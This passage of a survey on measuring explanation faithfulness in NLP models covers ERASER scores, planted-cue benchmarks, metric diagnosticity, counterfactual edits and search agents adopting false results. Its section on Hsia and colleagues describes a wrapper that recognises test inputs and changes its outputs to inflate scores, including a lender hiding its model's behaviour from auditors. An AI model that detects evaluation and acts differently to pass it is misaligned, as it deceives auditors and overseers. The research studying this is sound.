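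The other code exploits the evaluator. Anyone with access to the evaluator can keep a single word for which it outputs the desired label, so it agrees with the classifier by design. To do this without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator on the same data and combined their votes. With 50 words, the real evaluator's accuracy was 83.0%, just within the limit. With ten words, it was 80.0%, which counts as detection.

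Hsia and colleagues say these results undercut the motivation for EVAL-X. That is too strong, since EVAL-X detects codes like the single-pixel one. The word-frequency code passes because its words are real evidence for the label. It resembles the disguised selector of Zheng, Booth and colleagues, which picks words of praise after deciding on "positive". EVAL-X tests whether a rationale supports a label, and a rationale can do that even if the classifier relied on something else.

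Later work examines whether the choice of words itself carries information about the label. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding as conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes the label if knowing which words were selected gives information about the label beyond what the words themselves give. They also found encoding in explanations generated by a large language model. *Don't be fooled* (2023) describes a warning sign, which is that the selected features predict the true label better than the complete input does. It found this in attribution methods that use the class to choose features, but not in methods that take the probabilities of all classes into account.

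### A wrapper that recognises the test

Hsia and colleagues' other target was ERASER. Texts with words removed look different from ordinary ones, so a model can recognise when someone is testing it. They trained a BERT network, the detector, to sort inputs into three kinds: an original text, a rationale alone, or a text without its rationale. For the last two kinds it also had to identify the label that the original text received, which makes five categories in a task with two labels. A simple program, the wrapper, then set the output:

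- For an original text, it returns the original model's probabilities.
- For a rationale alone, it gives the identified label a probability of 1.
- For a text without its rationale, it gives the identified label a probability of 0.

To make higher scores better throughout, they reversed the sign of sufficiency. Adding the two scores then gives

[f(y | r) − f(y | x)] + [f(y | x) − f(y | x∖r)] = f(y | r) − f(y | x∖r)

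When comprehensiveness and reversed sufficiency are added, the output for the original text cancels out, leaving the probability for the rationale alone minus the probability for the rest of the text. The sum therefore cannot exceed 1, and a wrapper can reach that maximum without changing any ordinary prediction. In the film review, the full text gets a probability of 0.90, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and reversed sufficiency is −0.05, for a total of 0.55. A perfect wrapper outputs 1 for the rationale and 0 for the rest, so the two scores become 0.90 and 0.10, for a total of 1.

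In the experiments, the rationale was the top 10% of tokens. Each cell shows the score before and after wrapping.

| Explanation | Movies, comprehensiveness | Movies, reversed sufficiency | BoolQ, comprehensiveness | BoolQ, reversed sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 0.05 → 0.59 | −0.01 → 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.25 |
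| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.26 |
| Random | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 |

The F1 score stayed at 92.4 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ, but the comprehensiveness of attention explanations on Movies rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Wrapped random explanations scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for unwrapped LIME.

The random rows are identical for the two datasets, so one may be a copying error. The conclusion does not depend on these rows, because wrapped random explanations also beat unwrapped LIME on the three other datasets tested. On FEVER, wrapped random explanations had a comprehensiveness score of 0.91, compared with 0.09 for unwrapped LIME.

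Sufficiency rose much less on Movies because it had little room to rise. The original model's confidence was already 85.8% on the rationales alone, and still 77.7% without them. The detector also made mistakes, with accuracy ranging from 77.5% to 99.8%. With a perfect detector, attention's reversed sufficiency could not have remained below 0. On FEVER and MultiRC, the detector sometimes misclassified original texts as altered, which lowered F1 by up to 1.5 points.

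The explanations stayed the same because they still came from the original model. An auditor who ran LIME on the wrapped model might get different ones, since LIME also deletes words.

### A bad target or a bad measure?

The title of Hsia and colleagues' paper refers to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They conclude that the scores are unsuitable as benchmarks. They consider it legitimate to try to raise a benchmark score, because benchmarks exist to encourage this. A good benchmark's score must therefore be hard to raise without real progress, but the wrapper raises ERASER's scores without improving any explanation. This differs from memorising the test answers, a form of cheating possible on any benchmark, because the wrapper needs only training data and works on reviews outside that data.

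It is less clear whether the result also discredits the scores of ordinary models. The wrapped model gives "positive" almost no probability when the highlighted words are missing, so 0.89 correctly describes how it responds to deletion. It would be wrong to infer that those words mattered just as much when it processed the full review, because the original model produced that output, and deleting the same words from the original model's input lowered its confidence by only 0.18.

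The experiment does not show that ordinary models switch behaviour in this way. An ordinary classifier uses the same parameters for complete and shortened texts and is not trained to tell them apart. Its response to missing words may still be misleading, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments with retraining and random seeds. Hsia and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to change how much we trust scores from models not optimised for the test.

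A comparison with random tokens would expose the simplest version of the trick, in which the explanations are themselves random. The detector in that version reacts when any random 10% of the words are missing, so the highlighted tokens would score no better than another random set in the same wrapped model. Hsia and colleagues did not run this check, and someone could evade it by training the detector to ignore random deletions.

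The danger is greatest when the party being audited supplies the model. A lender that expected an auditor to delete parts of loan applications could add a wrapper to its model and control the result of the test. Hsia and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which a similar wrapper hid a classifier's use of a sensitive feature from LIME. Training the model on masked text beforehand would not help the auditor, because the lender could add the wrapper afterwards.

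Optimisation can distort the scores even when nobody intends fraud. A developer who trains twenty models and keeps the one with the best comprehensiveness score may simply be choosing the one most sensitive to missing words. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) points out that testers must also choose at least three settings for faithfulness metrics, and shows that this makes the results open to manipulation.

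Similar problems arise when language models explain themselves in words. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) shows that a model could get a perfect score on one faithfulness test by repeating its entire input in every explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses faithfulness as a training target, so it also checks whether models learn to copy long passages of the prompt or to disclose less.

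## Models with known answers: checking explanations and metrics against a planted cause

Suppose a general hospital and a cancer centre pool their X-rays to train a classifier, and the cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Most of the cancer cases come from the centre, so the classifier may learn to predict cancer from the timestamp. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* to show what explanations are for and why they are hard to check. With real data, nobody knows in advance which accidental clues a model has learned.

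Researchers can plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and then check whether an attribution method ranks it highest. Sarpong and Commey point out that a planted cue provides a known answer about what the model relies on, which human-marked rationales cannot do. Yang and Kim (2019) built an early benchmark of this kind for images in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*.

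### Making sure the model uses the cue

A model may ignore a cue even if the cue predicts the label perfectly. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful explanation of this network would highlight only the edge, so it would score poorly on a test that counted both areas as the correct answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) therefore distinguishes the features that determine the labels in the data from the features that influence the model's output. Testing faithfulness requires knowing which features influence the output.

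Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by making all the other evidence less useful. In a task with two classes, they keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, and then add a cue that matches the new label. Without the cue, no model can expect an accuracy above

max(r, 1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the new labels are random and this limit is 50%. A model that then labels 97% of 1,000 test texts correctly must be using the cue, because the chance of doing so by luck is practically zero.

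Zhang and colleagues go further and set a network's weights by hand, so that it counts the pixels of certain colours. This removes any doubt about what the network uses, but makes it less like the trained models people want to explain.

### Special tokens in reviews and comments

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept most of their training data realistic. They used SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted made-up tokens at random positions, and gave each copy the label that the tokens indicated, whatever the text said. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. There were three types of cue:

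- **Single token:** one token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

For the last two types, the researchers also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a single token did not predict the label.

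To confirm that the models used the cues, they trained one model with the altered copies and one without, and tested both on texts that all contained the cue. The models trained with the copies were at least 99.7% accurate, and those trained without them were 50% accurate. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

For the token-in-context cue, this check doesn't show whether the model used the third token. Every test text contained that token, so a model that ignored it would also have been 100% accurate. Training on ordinary texts with a lone token should have discouraged this. To find out whether it did, a tester could remove the third token and see whether the output changes.

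Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belonged to the cue, using only the top token for the single-token cue and the top two for the others. The table shows results for SST-2. "Gradient" is the length of the gradient vector, and "gradient × input" multiplies the gradient by the token's own vector.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair |
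|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

For the LSTM, every method did better than random scores, which had a precision of 0.06 to 0.10. But the best method depended on the model. Gradient × input did better than the plain gradient on all three cues for the LSTM, but much worse on all three for BERT.

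Success on an easy cue also did not guarantee success on a harder one. For the LSTM on IMDb, gradient × input found the single token every time, but its precision on the token-in-context cue was 0.35. On average, a user would have had to read down to the 212th token in the ranking to find both parts of that cue.

Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient vector instead of taking the vector's length lowered precision on the single-token cue from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Some earlier researchers had considered the length unsuitable because it cannot show whether a word supports or opposes the label. LIME's results depended on how it removed words. On BERT's token-in-context cue, its precision was 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, 0.62 when it used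 the mask token and 0.63 when it deleted them. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to handle the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token, which fits Hase and colleagues' argument about unfamiliar inputs.

LIME scored better than the gradient on six of seven datasets in ERASER, but here the gradient did better for BERT. The results don't directly contradict each other, since the models and tasks differ, but LIME has no built-in advantage in a test that only checks whether a known cue ranks at the top. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so the small differences in the table may not be reliable.

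Bastings and colleagues did not calculate comprehensiveness, but their design shows how that score could fail. Suppose an enthusiastic review contains the token for "positive", and an explanation correctly identifies that token. If a tester deletes it, the model can still use the praise to output "positive" with high confidence, so comprehensiveness will be close to 0. If the same review contains the token for "negative", deleting it should reverse the output and give a high score, even though the explanation is equally correct in both cases. Bastings and colleagues also ran a version in which the cue always contradicted the original label, and their results were very similar. That version would be a fairer test of comprehensiveness.

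### Articles in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues hid their cue in very common words. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Their average share of the attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

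In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. Those in the second half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. The useful articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, but the standard deviation across runs was 25.7 points. In one run the model put nearly all its attention on them, but retraining did not consistently reproduce this.

This is stronger evidence against attention as an explanation than Jain and Wallace's comparisons with other importance measures, because the model certainly used the articles and an attention heat map would not have shown it. Jain and Wallace's explanation, that an LSTM mixes information from different words, probably applies here too.

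Select-then-predict models did much better. Zhou and colleagues tested Lei and colleagues' design and a later variant, set to keep between 7% and 15% of the words. All but one of the models selected the articles almost perfectly, and the other mostly kept the first few words of each review. When some of the articles were useless, the rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles, but Lei and colleagues' design in particular kept some useless ones and missed some useful ones. Including useless articles is more misleading than missing useful ones, because a reader would conclude that the useless ones mattered, whereas a rationale that misses a few useful ones is not necessarily unfaithful, since one "the" is enough to reveal the label. The researchers did not find any models in which the selected words served as a code for the answer.

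### When the cue is something missing

In the X-ray example, a classifier could also use the absence of a timestamp as evidence that a patient is healthy. Zhou and colleagues tested this with photographs of birds. They gave the images random labels, altered only those of one class, for example with a watermark or a blur, and trained 100 classifiers. For the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy, all the importance should have fallen on the area where the alteration was or would have been. No attribution method consistently came close to this. The best was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. When the area covered 40% of the image, SHAP assigned it 69% of the importance on average. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence.

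Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar difference inside GPT-2 Small. They compared pairs of nearly identical texts in which they knew what had changed, and scored the model's internal features rather than its input words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.792 at finding inserted sentiment and 0.520 at finding where sentiment had been deleted. Highlighting words has an even more basic limitation, because if a classifier labels a review "negative" for containing no praise, there is no word to highlight.

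### Diagnosticity

Researchers can use known answers to test metrics as well as explanations. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) begins with a case in which two metrics conflict. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's explanation ranked last of four by sufficiency but first by a metric based on label changes. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics measure different things by design, which would explain such conflicts, but a researcher still has to choose one.

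Chan and colleagues propose choosing by diagnosticity, the probability that a metric F prefers the more faithful of two explanations, u and v:

D(F) = P(F prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

To estimate it, they take a set Z of pairs in which u is the more faithful explanation and count how often the metric agrees:

D(F) ≈ (number of pairs in Z for which F prefers u) / (number of pairs in Z)

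A metric that gets three of four pairs right has a diagnosticity of 75%. It is hard to find pairs for which the right answer is known. Chan and colleagues used random scores for v. For u, they used LIME, leave-one-out, the gradient or integrated gradients, and assumed that any of these is very likely to be more faithful than random scores. They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset (SST, IMDb or AG News) and model (BERT or a simpler convolutional network, CNN).

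| Metric | BERT | CNN | Average runs of the model per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation between importance and probability as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between importance and probability as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
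| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The four scores based on probabilities generally did better than the two based on label changes. ERASER's two scores had the highest averages and took little computation, and Chan and colleagues recommend using them.

The figure in the last row, about 8%, is far below chance mostly because ties count as failures. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually score 0, and the metric seldom ranks the wrong one higher.

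### Random scores as the unfaithful explanation

Chan and colleagues prove that if u is the more faithful explanation with probability at least 1 − ε, their estimate of diagnosticity is off by at most ε. They assume that ε is small but don't measure it. If ε were 0.2 and the measured diagnosticity were 77%, the true value could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. Basu and Chakraborty found that explanations often did no better than random sets of words, so ε may not be small.

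A more serious problem is that random scores are easy to beat. A metric that just counted the words of praise or blame among the top-ranked words of a film review would usually score LIME's explanation above a random one, so its diagnosticity would be high even though it never runs the model. In practice, a metric needs to distinguish faithful explanations from plausible but unfaithful ones, which is much harder than distinguishing explanations from noise. Two of the methods that supplied u, LIME and leave-one-out, also work by removing words, which gives the removal metrics a further advantage.

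A metric's diagnosticity also varies between studies, because it depends heavily on how researchers build the pairs and count ties. When Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity to test their soft versions of ERASER's scores, they obtained much lower figures for the ordinary versions than Chan and colleagues had. On SST with BERT, comprehensiveness scored 41%, compared with 75% in the earlier study. The two studies used different attribution methods, and ties were probably more common in the later one. Zhao and Aletras also noticed that real explanations of long texts often repeat the same word. In one medical abstract, the top 20% of tokens repeated the drug name "aliskiren" several times and included many function words. A random selection was more varied and scored slightly higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.853 compared with 0.813.

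Chan and colleagues suggest that future work should use simple models, such as linear regression, whose true explanation is known.

### Changing the reason for an answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, use a more demanding comparison than random scores. They study explanations that language models write in words, and create two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. Asked "Is Rihanna a singer?", both versions should answer "No", because the researchers have made one treat her as a researcher and the other treat her as a lawyer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful to the first version but not the second, and the reverse is true of "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer". Both explanations are fluent and support the answer, so a metric cannot succeed just by giving nonsense a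 low score.

Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the metric, applied to one version, gives a higher score to the explanation that matches that version:

D(F) = (1/|Z|) × Σ 1[F(e₁, M₁) > F(e₂, M₁)]

M₁ is the edited model under test, e₁ is the explanation that fits it, e₂ is the explanation that fits the other version, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava changed the model's beliefs through its prompt. They generated explanations to match the edits, with help from GPT-4o on one task, instead of using the model's own.

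They tested seven metrics with Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). The table shows results on three of the four tasks for the five metrics that apply to reasoning that comes before the answer, with Qwen first and Gemma second. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the metric does | Checking facts | Counting objects | Combining several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the reasoning short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
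| Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Inserts a mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Rewords the reasoning | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| Compares which input words matter for the answer and for the reasoning | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

On the same task, replacing the reasoning with dots picked the right explanation 82% of the time for Qwen and 28% for Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that such results partly reflect how each model reacts to strange input, a problem that also affects ERASER's scores. Rewording, which keeps the text natural, was the most reliable. It scored above 0.5 for both models on all four tasks. The difference was significant in five of the eight cases, and the highest score was 0.609. On the task that combined several facts, no metric was significantly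 better than guessing.

Tied scores also distort these results. Two metrics with coarse scores, which tie often, had a diagnosticity close to zero throughout. When the researchers gave the dots metric a yes-or-no score instead of a continuous one, its diagnosticity for Qwen on fact checking fell from 0.824 to 0.008.

The results of the fourth task, which involved analogies, are hard to use because the edits probably did not work. After a successful edit, the matching explanation should be more predictable for the model than the other one. This was true for nearly all the pairs in the fact-checking task but fewer than half in the analogy task, perhaps because the models had learned the real capital cities too well. The explanations labeled "faithful" in the analogy task may therefore not have been faithful.

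Even where the edits passed, the check is weaker than the one Bastings and colleagues used. A model whose prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher will assign that sentence a high probability whether or not its answer depends on it. A better check would be to remove the statement and see whether the answer changes to "Yes". Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test with edits to the model's parameters and with explanations the models wrote themselves. Scores were generally lower, but the pattern across metrics was similar.

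Their results are about metrics for written explanations, so they do not directly contradict Chan and colleagues' favourable results for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But they show how much harder the task becomes when the unfaithful explanation is sensible.

### Models with nothing to learn

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on randomly labeled sequences of 20 tokens, such as a jumble of full stops and commas. With no planted cue, the models could do no better than chance, so over many sequences, an explanation method should not favor any position or token.

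The methods were biased towards certain positions and tokens. The researchers recorded which token each method ranked first and measured how far the results were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the full stops and commas, the plain gradient's position bias was 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, and with ModernBERT it was strongly biased towards the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16 respectively. ModernBERT tended to show less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular tokens.

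ERASER's scores did not detect this. On sequences of varied punctuation marks, the gradient had the largest position bias of the six methods for BERT, at 0.44, compared with 0.23 to 0.31 for the others. Comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for every method, and sufficiency was also close to 0. These scores are arguably correct, because no token made much difference to the output. Kamp and colleagues suggest using them to check whether a model has learned anything. But a comprehensiveness score near 0 can mean either that the explanation is bad or that there was nothing to explain.

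The random labels also guarantee only that the data contain no pattern, so a trained model could still be slightly more sensitive to the first token. The gradient would then correctly rank that token first. Kamp and colleagues attribute much of the bias to the methods because different methods disagreed about the same model. This disagreement is reasonable evidence, but it does not show which method was right.

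The researchers also trained the models to recognise texts about causes and effects. They put the three sentences of each text in every possible order, so each sentence appeared equally often in each position. The models had F1 scores above 0.98. Explanations for BERT slightly favoured the last sentence, especially when the text described no causes.

### From planted cues to ordinary models

Planted cues are unusually simple. The tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted occurred nowhere else in the data and always predicted the label when the rule applied. A real classifier usually combines many weak clues, some of which duplicate each other, and there may be no short list of words that a correct explanation must contain.

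Some real cues resemble the planted ones, though. Bastings and colleagues cite studies in which BERT learned to largely ignore the rest of an IMDb review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". No single word in that phrase reveals the rating, and word order matters, much as in the token-in-context and ordered-pair cues. Planted tokens are therefore a reasonable test of whether an explanation method can find cues of this kind, but a weaker test of whether it can explain how a model weighs a thoughtful, mixed review.

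Zhang and colleagues treat such experiments as a test that a method can fail but never conclusively pass. If a method misses a cue that a model certainly uses, users cannot assume that the method works for every model of that type. A method that finds the cue may still miss others. The reversal between BERT and the LSTM shows that even a failure may apply only to some models.

Calculating the known answer can also bring back the problems of removal tests. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's true importance as the change in output when they remove it from a synthetic image, table or time series. Because they generate the data, they can remove a feature without leaving a strange gap. But this is leave-one-out scoring, so in the OR model it would give both sentences an importance of 0.

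Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a real model, developers train similar models that must use certain known features and check that the planned method finds those features. An auditor who suspected that a lender's model used postcodes could plant a similar clue in a copy of the training data, train a model on it, and see which methods detect the clue. This would help the auditor choose a method, but it would not show whether the lender's own model uses postcodes.

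## Editing or withholding evidence: does the model read what it is given?

Researchers can also test whether a model uses the evidence its task requires, without scoring any explanation. A person answering a question about an article needs to read both, so a tester can alter or remove either one and see what the model does. The tester might withhold the evidence, replace part of it with something false, or edit it so that a different answer becomes correct.

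### Withholding the question or the first sentence

Ju and colleagues tested the effect of withholding the question on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about documents. They trained a BERT model that answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, then ran it again with every question replaced by an empty string and the documents and answer options left in place. The model chose the same option as before for 64.0% of the items, and in most of those cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

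Without seeing the questions, the model kept 68.4% of its correct answers and 55.4% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy with the questions was 65.7%, so it got at least about 45% of all items right without them (0.657 × 0.684). Guessing among four options would get 25%.

Even when the question is removed, the options can reveal a lot about it. One item has the options "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent". The missing question must ask about somebody's attitude, and a careful reader could look for one in the document. A model that uses the question when it is present, and otherwise relies on the document and options, would keep its answer, as would a model that never uses the question. The OR model likewise keeps its answer when one of its two sentences is missing. Ju and colleagues conclude that the question was not essential for these predictions, which seems right, but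 the model may still have used the question when it was present.

Earlier experiments withheld the first sentence of each pair in SNLI, where the task is to judge how the second sentence relates to the first. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) cites two studies in which classifiers labelled about 69% of the pairs correctly from the second sentence alone. These classifiers must have used accidental clues. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples "sleeping", "tv" and "cat", which often appear in contradictions but almost never in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first.

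However, the researchers had trained these classifiers on second sentences alone. The result shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but a model trained on both sentences may or may not use it. Ju and colleagues' experiment tests more directly whether a model uses its input, because they blanked the question for a model trained with questions.

### Editing the text so that the correct answer changes

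Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. The edited reviews had to be coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8. The workers produced 2,440 pairs of reviews, 488 of them for testing. They also revised sentence pairs from SNLI, changing one sentence and leaving the other intact.

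An LSTM trained on the original reviews labelled 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of the revised ones. If it had ignored the edits, it would have repeated its old labels and scored about 21%, because every correct label had changed. It therefore responded to many of the edits, but not reliably. BERT did better on the revised reviews, but on the sentence pairs its accuracy fell by more than 30 points when workers had revised only the first sentence. A model that relied on the unchanged second sentence would tend to repeat its old answer.

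Some of the LSTM's drop in accuracy may instead be due to the workers' edits, which evidently had patterns of their own. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the model on revised reviews only, it scored 89.1% on revised reviews and 62.5% on originals, so each version of the model did worse on the kind of review it had not been trained on. Training on both kinds raised accuracy to 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the revisions. Combining original and revised data also removed the shortcut in SNLI, since a classifier given only the second sentences from the combined data did little better than guessing.

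Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset write the edits, because they know best what it is meant to test. They did this for ten datasets and found that one person could often produce 1,000 examples in about a week. One edit changes "once" to "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career, which reverses the order of two events. They call a group of such slightly altered inputs a contrast set. Models did significantly worse on the contrast sets than on the original test data, by up to 25%.

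They also define a stricter measure than accuracy, called contrast consistency. For an original text x with contrast set C(x), a model is consistent if

ŷ(x′) = y′ for every x′ in C(x)

where ŷ(x′) is the model's prediction for the altered text x′ and y′ is the correct label. If we treat each original review and its revision as one set, the accuracies of Kaushik and colleagues' LSTM imply a consistency between 35% and 55.7%. Sets of different sizes are not comparable, though. A model that is right 80% of the time, independently for each text, would be consistent on 64% of sets of two and 41% of sets of four.

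A model that fails on a contrast set has not properly learned the distinction being tested. Gardner and colleagues stress that a model can pass without having learned it, because annotators cannot write every relevant edit.

A changed answer is also weak evidence if the model changes its answers too readily. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, therefore compared edits that change the correct label with edits that don't. For example, "There's a cat on the pc" implies "There's a cat on the machine", but the implication fails if "pc" is replaced with "tree" and "machine" with "fruit tree". "There are no students yet" implies "There are no first-year students yet", and the implication still holds if "students" is replaced with "people" and "first-year students" with "women".

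For a BERT model trained on SNLI, word changes that should alter the label had an average effect of 0.350 on the prediction, and those that should not had an average effect of 0.341. Testing only the label-changing edits might have suggested that the model was using the relation between the two words. The difference was much larger for a RoBERTa model trained on a different dataset, with effects of 0.613 and 0.343.

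### Replacing the answer in a passage

When a task has only two labels, any disturbance that changes the prediction will produce the new correct label. Questions with open-ended answers allow a more specific test. Longpre and colleagues introduced the standard version in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took questions whose answer is a name and replaced that name with another in the passage containing it.

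Suppose a passage gives Berlin as the capital of Germany, and a tester changes "Berlin" to "Lisbon". If the model now answers "Lisbon", it almost certainly took the word from the passage, since nothing else would suggest that answer. If the tester deleted "Berlin" instead, they could predict only that the answer might change, and the gap left in the sentence could itself change it. Substituting "Lisbon" leaves a sentence that is false but ordinary. *FIDES* (2026) points out that keeping the rest of the passage fixed also helps when testing systems that search for their own evidence, because if the model gives the old answer, the reason cannot be that the search failed to find a relevant passage.

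An answer of "Lisbon" still doesn't show that the model understood the sentence, because it might have picked the only city in the passage. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers altered passages so that they no longer supported an answer. The models mostly ignored the changes and still gave a plausible name from the passages. A tester can check for this by keeping the name and changing what the sentence says about it.

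Results have varied with the type of model. According to *ViAdminShift* (2026), Longpre and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to answer questions relied too much on memorised answers after a substitution. Later work found that large language models accept a coherent false passage, but often give the memorised answer when they also receive a passage that supports it.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, applied the same idea to web search. They gave 14 models 418 factual questions and let them search freely, while another model rewrote the search results to contain a false answer. Among runs in which the false answer appeared in the results, the adoption rate is the share in which it reached the user.

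| False answer | Example, for the German chancellor | Mean adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% |
| Invented | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% |
| Unrelated | 11 | 12.6% |

The models adopted the plausible false answer 56.4% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without searching. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did somewhat better on a smaller set of questions. They adopted the plausible false answer about half the time overall, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they could answer without searching.

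A high adoption rate is a success if the test is of reading, but Yang and colleagues treat it as a failure because someone who searches the web wants the true answer, whatever the results contain. The table also suggests that the models compare search results with what they learned in training, so rejecting "11" is little evidence that a model didn't read it. Testers who look only at final answers will miss cases where a model expressed doubt about the result in its written reasoning, and even mentioned the correct value, but then gave the false one as its answer without a warning.

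Developers have also begun to train models on such passages. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) substitutes names to produce training data that teaches models to follow the text they receive. A model trained this way should do well on substitution tests, but it may have learned little more than to copy names from passages.

A test that mixes several kinds of edit is harder to pass by copying. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used six kinds, with 300 pairs of original and edited evidence for each. Paraphrases and irrelevant additions should leave the answer unchanged, while deletions and changes to a relation, a value or the scope of a claim should alter it. The search agent responded correctly to 92.21% of the paraphrases but only 69.36% of the edits that changed the meaning. The first figure should be read alongside the second, because an agent that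 never changed its answer would do well on paraphrases. Some of the failures were errors of logic. For example, after reading that not all of six sensors had passed a test, the agent concluded that some had passed, although it was possible that none had.

### Support and dependence in citations

Many systems that search for evidence also cite it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the answer, and faithful only if the answer also depended on that passage. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from memory and then search for a passage that mentions Berlin. If it cites one that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization.

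Other researchers call a citation "faithful" as long as the source supports the claim. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), the share of such citations rose from 0.45 to 0.58 when the model saw 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400. This increase doesn't show whether the model used the sources it cited.

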